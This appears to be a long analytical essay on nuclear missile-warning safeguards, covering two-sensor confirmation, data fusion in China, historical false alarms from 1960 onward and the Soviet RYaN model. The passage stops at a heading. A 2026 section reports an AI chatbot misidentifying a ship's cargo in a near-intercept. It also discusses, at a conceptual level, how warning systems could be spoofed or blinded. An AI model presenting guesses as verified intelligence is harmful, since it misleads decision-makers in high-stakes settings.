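In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a warning, such as pressing the release button twice. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. The same person takes both actions, so the rule guards against accidental releases but not against a convincing false signal. Relaxing the rule saves very little time and makes an accidental report more likely when people are most inclined to believe one.

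The 2004 directive defined a false report as one that did not meet the release criteria "and did not actually occur". A spoofed launch that met every criterion would therefore have counted not as a false report but as a "valid event", which the directive defined as any reported event that met the criteria. The 2011 instruction closed this gap by changing "and" to "or", so a report of a launch that never happened now counts as false however convincing it was. The change may have been meant only to tidy the drafting.

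The definition of a mission failure still has a similar gap, because it covers only events that meet the release criteria. If an attacker disguised a launch well enough that it did not meet those criteria, the crew would miss a real attack without committing a mission failure. A unit's error record could therefore look good even after a successful deception.

To correct a false report, the unit sends a cancellation message and opens a voice conference. The Missile Warning Center then questions the other units and gives a summary. If a faulty system is producing the errors, the unit may shut down its own transmissions. Under the instruction, however, staff should expect some users not to answer during real events, because those users may have more urgent work. Some people who received the original report may therefore not hear the correction immediately.

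### Dual phenomenology as a working rule

Strategic warning depends on radars as well as satellites. According to Space Operations Command, satellite reports "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". The Department of Defense Inspector General (2018), in a redacted evaluation completed in September 2016, says the radars independently confirm whether a launch seen by satellite is an inbound threat.

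Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, links the Pentagon's written guidance on missile warning to false warnings in 1979 and 1980. (Peter L. Hays of George Washington University is not the Peter Hayes who analysed SI 534-16.) He also describes an older safeguard, which separated the command that assessed attacks from the one that would carry out a response. He writes that the term "dual phenomenology" does not appear in unclassified government documents, but the released copy of SI 534-16 uses it.

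It is unclear how strict the two-sensor rule is. Hays calls it a requirement. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer based on open sources, states that an alert goes out only after two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. But under SI 534-16, a single sensor crew can notify command centres of a detection. Most likely, one sensor is enough to get officers on the telephone, but they want a second before they report with high confidence that an attack is under way. The Pentagon handbook that Hays quotes uses even weaker wording, stating that two sources "help clarify the operational situation". This wording does not forbid the president, who has sole authority to order a launch, from acting on one sensor.

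The rule protects best against a fault in one sensor or a natural event that resembles a missile in only one way. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket plume, but it does not produce a radar track heading for North America. A real rocket on a peaceful flight may produce both a plume and such a track, so officers can still misinterpret accurate data from two sensors.

The rule also offers little protection against errors that arise after the two streams of data meet. Even a single stream can appear to confirm itself. The American system sends each satellite report over a fast link and again over a slower link built to survive an attack, and computers must delete the second copy, or one detection could look like two. Exercises carried a related risk because, under the 2004 directive, theatre units ran them on operational hardware and software as far as possible. To distinguish the simulation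 from a real attack, the units telephoned the warning centre 30 minutes and 5 minutes before injecting simulated launches, and crews began their spoken reports with "exercise, exercise, exercise".

Two types of sensor can confirm an attack only where both can detect it. SI 534-16 rates infrared and radar coverage separately, and rates each green if it covers at least 75 per cent of the threat area. If each covered exactly 75 per cent and their gaps did not overlap, both would be rated green but only half the area would have dual coverage. The actual overlap is probably larger, since the satellites cover the whole globe, but it depends on the radars working.

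The Inspector General found that no single person or organisation in the Air Force was responsible for funding, modernising and sustaining the six radar sites, some of which dated from the 1960s. Some spare parts did not meet specifications, and staff repaired or altered parts to keep the radars running. Redactions hide the radars' availability and failure rates, so outsiders cannot work out how often the United States has had only one type of sensor watching a given approach.

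An attacker could also exploit the rule by blinding one type of sensor. Slides by Postol (2022), a physicist who studies missile warning, show how a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could stop a radar from searching the sky behind the explosion for tens of minutes. Officers who insisted on radar confirmation might then miss a real attack. But the explosion itself would be strong evidence of an attack, and American satellites carry separate sensors for nuclear explosions. Cruise missiles and bombers are a harder problem because they give off much less heat than a ballistic missile and do not follow a predictable arc.

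### Data fusion and China's counterstrike

China now has both large warning radars and infrared satellites. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite the assessment in a December 2025 Pentagon report that China uses them to prepare an "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. China therefore has the equipment for dual phenomenology, but Richter and Tom think it probably has no rule requiring it.

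A 2020 Chinese military textbook treats rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert as necessary, and says very little about false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence found that Chinese writers worried mainly about misses, unlike American military analysts. More recently, a director at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy received praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

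Chinese researchers study false alarms mostly as an engineering problem. Richter and Tom describe papers on what misleads infrared satellites and on combining several radar scans to reject false detections. Other researchers, including some linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang, want to identify ballistic missiles by combining data from several sensors, a method called data fusion. Some Chinese analysts hope that artificial intelligence will distinguish real attacks from false alarms and give leaders more time.

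Fusing data from several sensors can reduce the effect of noise in any one of them and keep the system working if one fails, but the fused result can hide what each sensor detected. Suppose, with invented figures, that an infrared signal is a million times more probable during an attack than otherwise. The radar detects nothing, which is a hundred times less probable during an attack. If the software treats the two readings as independent, their combined likelihood ratio is 10,000. Two moderate detections with a ratio of 100 each would also give 10,000, so an officer who saw only the final score could not tell the two cases apart. In the second case both sensors support the warning, while the first is what one would expect if someone had spoofed the infrared channel.

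Designers can avoid this by showing each sensor's result beside the fused result. Richter and Tom's list of signs that would point to dual phenomenology in China includes separate algorithms for each type of sensor and evidence that commanders use fused results only as advice.

Richter and Tom find few signs in published papers that China requires dual phenomenology, but this is weak evidence that it has no such rule. Engineers publish methods they find interesting, and a paper on sensor fusion does not show what is installed in a command post or what an officer must check before calling the leadership. China also has good reason to keep its launch procedures secret, so outsiders can learn little from the lack of public discussion. The same method would give a similar picture of the United States. Saltini and colleagues describe American software that already combines raw sensor feeds, and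 they expect artificial intelligence to do more of this, yet the United States has a documented practice of dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom acknowledge that it is difficult to judge with high confidence whether China requires it.

The evidence that China wants to keep people in charge of launch decisions is somewhat better. In 2021 a writer in the Chinese military's newspaper used two past false alarms to argue against automated retaliation, and in November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom therefore think an automated Chinese launch system is unlikely. But an officer or leader who makes the final decision may still have only a fused verdict to base it on.

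### What is known of Russia's system

Public evidence on Russia's present system is thinner. Saltini and colleagues describe Russian nuclear command as a vast Cold War network, like the American one, that serves a single decision-maker. Postol shows that Russia also has both types of sensor, with warning radars at Olenegorsk, in the north-west, and satellites in two kinds of orbit. However, the two satellites he names date from the early 1990s, and Russia began launching a newer series, Tundra, in 2015. His slides are therefore a poor guide to how much of the globe Russia's satellites can watch today. They also don't show whether Russian officers must wait for radar confirmation before they report an attack.

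### What machines do and what people decide

Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred parts of their account because much of the American system is classified. The following description draws on both their account and the military documents.

| Step | Done by machines | Done by people | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Software flags data that cross preset thresholds | Operators judge whether the event meets the release criteria | Criteria redacted in the 2004 directive |
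| Sending a report | Computers distribute the message | In theatre units, an operator releases it | Rules from 2011, possibly superseded |
| Combining reports | Computers match reports and delete duplicates | Warning-centre staff check them and identify false ones | Any present use of artificial intelligence is inferred |
| Assessing an attack | Software analyses and displays the threat | NORAD's commander assesses attacks on North America | Roles documented, software partly inferred |
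| Ordering a launch | Software presents options, and prepares the order after the decision | The president decides | Stated policy |

Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that the most advanced artificial intelligence is already entering the American system. They cite, among other things, OpenAI and Anthropic's work with the government's nuclear laboratories. This work shows official interest, but those laboratories do not run the warning centres. Stronger evidence is that General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that his command would use artificial intelligence to speed up human decisions.

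The released copy of SI 534-16 mostly conceals the backup procedures staff would follow if both main processing stations lost the ability to issue strategic warnings. Hayes suggests that people called "walkers" might carry information between consoles. This is doubtful, because the directive from U.S. Strategic Command lists "Slow Walker" as a type of infrared message, alongside reports of fires and explosions. Hayes's list of the ten measures the command uses to grade its warnings is informed guesswork, because the measures are redacted.

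Congress has stated that artificial intelligence "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Cotton went further, in a statement quoted by Hays, and promised a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing decisions by the President". "Informing" could cover the whole chain from the satellite to the briefing, where software already selects what people see. An operator who can look at the infrared and radar data separately can still reject a false alarm, while an operator who receives only a combined score has much less to check, even though both are in the loop.

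## False alarms on record, 1960 to 2026

Since 1960, missile warning officers have several times received false reports of a nuclear attack. The causes have included the moon, test data, a faulty computer chip, sunlight on clouds and a Norwegian research rocket. Nobody fired a nuclear weapon in response, but officials and historians still disagree about whether the safeguards worked or the officers were lucky.

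### How often officers faced an alarm

The best count comes from two US senators who investigated after NORAD's computers sent false warnings in June 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of telephone conference. Duty officers at four command posts hold a missile display conference when a sensor picks up something unusual or when staff change how the sensors are set up. If NORAD's commander thinks there may be a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the forces take their first steps to survive an attack. A missile attack conference would bring in the president.

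| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Warning systems detected a possible threat about three times every two weeks in 1979 and about five times every two weeks in early 1980. Officers dismissed nearly all of these detections at the first level of review. No alarm had ever led to a missile attack conference.

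The figures leave out false information produced by NORAD's own computers and communications equipment, which NORAD did not record before June 1980. Its spokesmen guessed that this might happen two or three times a year. The senators had no better number, although they had exact counts of ambiguous detections. Errors inside NORAD were the more dangerous problem, since they caused two of the four threat assessment conferences.

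### The moon and the sun

The American radar station at Thule, in Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960. Four days later it reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). The radar had detected the rising moon. This type of radar measures distance by timing the echo of each pulse. An echo from the moon takes more than two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses, so the echo can look like one from a much nearer object.

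The 99.9 per cent figure could allow only for errors the designers had thought of. The Air Force had asked in 1957 for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, according to Ray's official history of the radar network, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, but nobody had considered the moon. The station was also unfinished. To save money, the Air Force had left out the tracking radars, which were meant to reduce false alarms, and it did not declare the station ready for automatic operation until the end of January 1961. NORAD staff therefore had good reason to doubt the reports from Thule.

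Accounts differ on how they reached the right answer. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling, credits Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander. He asked his intelligence chief where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, and Slemon reasoned that the Soviet Union would not bomb its own leader. A 1973 book quoted by Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace group, describes twenty minutes of uncertainty in which aircraft took off and crews fuelled missiles. However, the book misidentifies the radar as "White Alice", a communications network in Alaska, so its other details are unreliable.

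If the story about Slemon is true, he used evidence that a radar fault could not have affected, but he had that evidence only because Khrushchev happened to be abroad. Scientists fixed the radar problem within weeks.

The Soviet Union had a similar false alarm from its own new sensors. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the early-warning satellite control centre south of Moscow when the computer reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. It rated the reliability of the report as high. Relations between the superpowers were very bad. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and in November a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, would alarm some Soviet officials.

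Soviet radars could not yet have confirmed a launch, because missiles from America would have stayed below the horizon for several more minutes. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm before he could know whether it was. He told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999 that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not trust the satellite system, which had been in service for about a year. He had thought the odds that the alarm was false were about even. The radars then detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had reached the satellite's sensor at an angle that set off the alarm.

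Petrov's argument that a real attack would have involved more missiles was weaker than it sounds. Five warheads could not have disarmed the Soviet Union, but they might have killed its leaders or cut their communications just before a larger attack. His distrust of the new satellites was a better reason to doubt the alarm. He later told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, trained to obey orders, and that another officer would probably have reported an attack.

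Even then, war would not have followed automatically. Petrov's superiors could have waited for radar data. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations stated that nobody would have decided to use nuclear weapons based on data from a single system, though Russia has an obvious interest in saying so. Petrov probably still spared his superiors a very dangerous few minutes, but it is much less certain that he prevented a war by himself.

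### Test data and a 46-cent chip

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet missile attack. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. Officers compared the warning with data from the satellites and radars. Neither had detected any missiles, and after about six minutes officials decided there was no attack, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*.

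Many accounts, including those by UPI (2019) and the Union of Concerned Scientists in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blame someone who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, corrects this in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Staff were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander was unsure whether a person or the computer was at fault, and his staff could not reproduce the failure. They had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get one because of a lack of funds.

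In the best-known story about this alarm, it nearly reached President Jimmy Carter. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, wrote that Colonel William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing.

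Gates heard this from Brzezinski, and some details conflict with other accounts. According to a later summary by the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, writes that the alarm began at 8:50 a.m. in Colorado, which was 10:50 a.m. in Washington. Brzezinski may have been remembering a different alarm, such as the one that began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980.

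That night the Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. The command's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Bomber crews still started their engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles as well.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the sequence made no sense as an attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The duty officer at the Pentagon then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, and NORAD's commander confirmed it. The incident lasted about 30 minutes, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum to Carter.

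The error came from the equipment NORAD used to send messages to the other command posts. To show that the lines were working, the equipment continuously sent a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the missile counts. A 46-cent chip failed and replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see the mistake because they had no display of what they were sending.

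The same equipment had already produced a six-second false warning on 28 May. After 3 June, programmers added a check for the error, but it did not immediately recognise the error when it recurred on 6 June, and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD had kept the system in the same configuration to find the fault, so the repeat helped to locate it. In July, however, Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported that the suspected chip had not failed again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

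NORAD then changed the format of the routine message and installed a display of its outgoing data. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. Officers already had direct data on submarine-launched missiles in June 1980, so they could check the first false report quickly. The radars that watched for land-based missiles still sent their data only through NORAD.

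### Real rockets that looked like attacks

The other two threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 were triggered by real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon detected part of an old rocket about to fall out of orbit and registered it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning. He told Brzezinski that the experience was "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

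In March 1980 a Soviet submarine crew fired four missiles near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of its training. Such launches were not unusual, but Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors had correctly detected the launch, but officers needed more tracking data to know where the missile was going.

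The most serious case of this kind occurred on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw a multi-stage rocket rising from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines patrolled. A single missile from there could have been the start of an attack, since a nuclear explosion high over Russia might have blinded its radars.

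Norway had notified Russia of the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. He spoke with his defence minister and the chief of the general staff while the radars tracked the rocket. After about eight minutes, by most accounts, it was clear that the rocket would not hit Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen.

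If Yeltsin's account is accurate, this is the only known false missile warning to reach a head of state for a decision. That claim depends heavily on his word, and the story suited him because he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and wanted to look in command. There is better evidence that the launch notice failed. Because the rocket was real, a second type of sensor would not have helped the Russian officers much, and they needed the letter from Norway instead.

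### Two false alarms outside missile warning, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated through the US military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. CNN revealed the episode that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report.

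Troops were preparing to board the Chinese ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and found the mistake. CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That claim is hard to judge, because boarding the ship could have had many outcomes short of war.

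The standard form appears to have made the chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence work. Similarly, in 1980, NORAD's test message was laid out like an attack warning, so a few wrong digits were enough to turn it into a false alarm. Officers in 1980 could check the sensors within minutes, but a reader of the 2026 report would have had to find the original intercepts and documents. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes people less likely to try. Schuler notes that the American military has no single standard for verifying information produced by AI.

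The second case was deliberate. Late on 1 November 2026, hackers broke into Air Alert, an officially supported Ukrainian app with millions of users, and sent warnings of radiation, chemical attack and fighting in the streets of Kyiv. One message announced the launch of an Oreshnik, a Russian missile that can carry nuclear warheads. The first warning appeared at about 10:48 p.m., according to The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026). About three hours later, the Russian emergencies ministry's app sent users an alert that nuclear warheads had been launched at every region of the country.

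Both governments acknowledged the intrusions. Ukraine's air force posted on Telegram that there was no radiation threat, and all-clear messages soon followed (AsiaOne, *Hackers hit Ukraine and Russia's emergency apps, send fake nuclear alerts*, 2026). The Russian ministry said the attack had not affected its main public warning system (Meduza, *Emergency alert apps hacked in Russia and Ukraine*, 2026). A previously unknown group called Hitcore Corp claimed the Ukrainian break-in, and a Kyiv group called DC8044 claimed the Russian one (Antoniuk, *Russian and Ukrainian hackers hijack emergency apps*, 2026). Reuters could not verify who was responsible.

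The wording of the alerts gave the hackers away. The Ukrainian alerts were in Russian, although Ukrainian law requires official messages to be in Ukrainian, and the Russian alert contained swearing and insults. Kyiv residents told reporters they had quickly guessed that the alerts were fake. But the Ukrainian messages used the app's usual recorded voice and arrived when the authorities were expecting a large Russian strike within days. A better-written message might have fooled more people, and even a clumsy one may make some users slower to take shelter next time.

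### What ended each alarm

| Cause | Incident | Evidence used to check it | Who judged it false | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | Moon at Thule, 1960 | Khrushchev's whereabouts, in one account | NORAD's deputy commander, in the same account | Disputed |
| Nature | Sunlight on clouds, 1983 | Small number of missiles; later, radar | Petrov | Minutes |
| Test data | NORAD simulation, 1979 | Satellites and radars | NORAD and Pentagon officers | About 6 minutes |
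| Fault | NORAD chip, June 1980 | Satellites and radars | Officers at each command post, then NORAD's commander | Minutes |
| Misread legitimate event | Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Further radar tracking | Russian commanders, with Yeltsin | About 8 minutes |
| Machine-generated error | Report on Chinese ship, 2026 | The original intelligence | Unnamed US officials | Not public |
| Deliberate falsehood | Ukrainian and Russian apps, 2026 | Other official channels | Ukraine's air force; Russia's emergencies ministry | Minutes in Ukraine; unclear in Russia |

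Officers used two kinds of check, and one was to ask whether the report made sense as an attack. That check worked in June 1980, when the numbers on the screens were random, and Petrov relied on it in 1983. It would have failed in November 1979, because the warning came from a simulation that engineers had written to look like a real Soviet attack, and it would fail against a competent deceiver for the same reason.

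The other check was to find information that had not passed through the suspect equipment. This worked in 1979 and 1980, and again with the Chinese ship, but it requires an independent source and enough time to consult it. Petrov had no such source until any missiles would have come within radar range. The Russians in 1995 had one in a government office, but nobody thought to consult it.

Cost-cutting also played a part. The Air Force had postponed Thule's tracking radars and turned down NORAD's request for a separate test computer. The radars and the computer might each have prevented a false alarm. Washington paid for a separate test facility after the 1979 false alarm, and *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the congressional audit office (GAO), accepted that this facility should prevent a repeat.

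### Whether any alarm was an enemy deception

No public evidence shows that an enemy caused any of the missile-warning alarms. The causes of most are well established. For example, anyone can calculate where the moon was on 5 October 1960. The explanations for 1979 and 1980 are less complete, because NORAD could not reproduce the 1979 failure and the chip suspected in 1980 later worked normally. But the released documents contain no sign of an intruder, and computers often fail in ways that engineers cannot reproduce.

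The known cases are too few to show that such deception is rare. Missile alarms with a known cause, including the falling rocket part and the Soviet training launch, had seven different causes, none of them deception. If deception caused a third of all serious alarms, a random sample of seven would still include no deception about 6 per cent of the time. These seven were also not chosen at random, and all happened by 1995, before states had much practice breaking into each other's computer networks.

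Secrecy makes the sample worse. The public did not learn of the six-second alarm of May 1980 until 2012. According to the National Security Archive, false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 remained almost unknown for many years. A government that found a foreign intruder in its warning system would have a stronger reason to keep quiet, since an announcement would reveal to the intruder what the government had noticed. If the government never found the intruder, its engineers would probably record the incident as a glitch. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried such an intrusion. The risk of real retaliation is a better reason to expect few attempts.

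The record is also subject to survivorship bias. If a false alarm had led to all-out nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it, so the absence of such a case is weak evidence that the system was safe rather than lucky. How far each alarm got before someone stopped it is better evidence, which is why it matters whether Yeltsin really had a decision to make in 1995.

Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" in the command posts after officers had decided that the data of 3 June were false. They asked whether the same crews could have dealt with a real attack that came after a burst of stray data. Their question raises a more practical worry about deception, though perhaps they did not intend it to. An attacker who could insert such data would only need officers to spend a few minutes looking for a computer fault while real missiles were on their way. This would be ambiguity-increasing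 deception, and it could work even if no one believed in a false attack. Dismissing false alarms quickly protects against an accidental launch, but it would also help this deception to work.

### Safeguards or luck

The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The machines had produced false information, but people had judged it correctly and would have had many later chances to stop a response. Starting the bombers' engines was a reversible precaution. Brown told Carter that there would be other false alerts but "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" because of them. Peter Huessy, a defence consultant writing for Warrior Maven, thinks claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated" and points out that no missile attack conference has ever taken place.

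Sagan thought this optimism was mistaken. He believed the alarms were caused by deeper faults in the command system's design, and that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless operator. The same errors could have been far more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, complained at the time of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, argued that plans to launch under attack had weakened the older safeguards.

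Safeguards deserve most of the credit for exposing the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. In both cases independent sensors contradicted the warning, as they would have in a crisis. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns to take missiles off high alert, attributes some of the scepticism in November 1979 to low tension between the superpowers. That explanation is only partly convincing, because relations were much worse in June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and officers still recognised the false data within minutes.

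Luck played a larger part in resolving the alarms of 1960 and 1983. No procedure ensured that Khrushchev would be in New York in 1960, or that Petrov, who distrusted the satellites, would be on duty in 1983. Petrov thought the odds that the alarm was real were even, so a small change in the evidence, such as fifty missiles instead of five, might have changed his report.

The record does not support Brown's "no chance" either. Between January 1979 and June 1980 there were four threat assessment conferences. If they occurred at random at that rate, the chance of at least one during a crisis as long as the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would be about one in eleven. False warnings did occur during the Cuban crisis, and officers dismissed them. But we cannot tell from a few correct judgments in crises whether the chance of a mistaken one is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

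Brown's assurance also covered only American decisions. On 3 June the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours. The Soviet Union could have detected such movements without knowing why they were happening. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already written to Carter that the alarm of November 1979 was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and received a reply that Shulman thought insulting. When reporters asked in 1980 whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, a defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as America's.

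## RYaN, a Soviet computer model of war indicators

In 1979 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, began using a computer to judge whether the United States might attack. The Russians called the project RYaN, from their words for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN when they added the word for "surprise". Both names covered a computer model of the balance of power and a worldwide search for signs of an attack. RYaN is the best-documented attempt to calculate strategic warning from indicators, although most of the released documents come from outside Russia. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described it to the American president in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), after reading hundreds of documents and interviewing American and British officials. East German files preserve some of the KGB's own instructions.

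### A score for the balance of power

The model reportedly held 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts believed had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The program fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. KGB experts considered their country safe at 60 and would have preferred 70. By 1984 the score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, received a monthly report.

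The score measured relative strength, not the probability of attack. The analysts assumed that the United States might strike once it was far enough ahead, although in the early 1950s it had had many times more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union and had not attacked. The score could also move closer to an alarm for reasons unrelated to war, such as an economic boom in the United States. If Soviet power stayed the same, a rise of one-eighth in American power would lower the score from 45 to 40.

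*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, examines the East German files, and its findings are hard to reconcile with the board's account. Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no sign that the KGB or its East German partners had ranked or weighted their indicators of attack, or decided how many would have to appear before they predicted one. The weights probably applied only to the balance-of-power model, not to the search for signs of attack. The board believed that officers' reports from abroad went into a database, but nothing released so far shows how they affected the score.

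### Parked cars and blood donors

The KGB catalogued the signs to search for in *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which deals with politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. By 1986 the list had 292 indicators, and East German intelligence reported that it could cover 226 of them to some degree. A few would be strong evidence, such as a request to NATO headquarters for permission to use nuclear weapons. Many others had ordinary causes, and the right-hand column below gives a possible one for each.

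| Indicator in the KGB's catalogue | A possible ordinary cause |
|---|---|
| Many official cars parked at the White House | A budget dispute |
| Officials unexpectedly leaving a reception at the same time | A late vote in Congress |
| A campaign for blood donors | A seasonal shortage |
| Mass slaughter of livestock | Disease or expensive feed |
| Closure of the largest museums | Repairs |
| More surveillance and expulsions of Soviet staff | More Soviet spying |

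The entry on museums adds that they might close "under the pretext of repair work", so an innocent explanation did nothing to reduce suspicion. The catalogue is inconsistent about military exercises. One entry treats unusual activity at NATO's military headquarters as a warning sign only if no large exercise explains it, while another includes troops held in training areas on the pretext of an exercise. An officer watching NATO manoeuvres could have found support for treating them as either harmless or a sign of war.

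The list could also have missed a real attack. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a KGB general, Lev Shapkin, telling East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which Markus Wolf headed, that about a third of the enemy's nuclear forces were always at high readiness. A decision to attack, Shapkin said, therefore need not set off every preparation on the list. Fischer thinks the scheme suited an earlier age, when states needed time to mobilise, and that entries such as the slaughter of cattle copied how the Soviet bloc itself would have prepared for war.

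### How expectation came back as evidence

In February 1983 KGB headquarters ordered its stations in NATO countries to look for preparations for a nuclear attack and to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. The rule was sensible because analysts need reports from uneventful periods to work out how often an indicator appears in peacetime. But the London station often failed to send its reports, and headquarters praised it for sending alarming ones.

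None of the political officers who worked on RYaN at the KGB's London station believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They kept reporting because Moscow kept asking for reports. In March 1984 the station sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at the Greenham Common air base. The information came from a British newspaper. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report on cruise missiles. The station also reported a local campaign for blood donors, which headquarters singled out as especially interesting. By custom, KGB stations did not name their specific sources, so readers in Moscow could easily mistake a newspaper story for secret intelligence.

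Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called this "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Suppose, with invented figures, that before Moscow asked about blood drives, its officers would have reported them in 20 per cent of fortnights before an attack and 1 per cent of peaceful ones. A report would then have a likelihood ratio of 20. After Moscow asks, the officers report blood drives in 60 per cent of fortnights before an attack and 50 per cent of peaceful ones, so the ratio falls to 1.2. An analyst who still uses the old ratio will treat an almost worthless report as strong evidence. Conditioning by an enemy lowers the ratio in the same way, but here the KGB's own request lowered it.

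The KGB reorganised the work in July 1984, but this problem remained. According to Wolf, officers abroad would receive tasks derived from the list but not the list itself, and their reports would go straight to the head of foreign intelligence. The analysts responsible for indicators would get material stripped of all clues to its source. These are normal ways to protect secrets, but they make it harder to notice that two reports come from the same broadcast.

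American behaviour could feed the circle too. If the KGB spied harder, Western governments would watch and expel more of its officers, and the catalogue counted both as signs of war. The FBI told the advisory board that American agencies running double agents had sometimes given the Soviet side material that could be taken to imply plans for a pre-emptive attack. The board's account does not suggest that the agencies meant to frighten Moscow, but a deceiver who did could have used the same channel.

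### American probes and Able Archer 83

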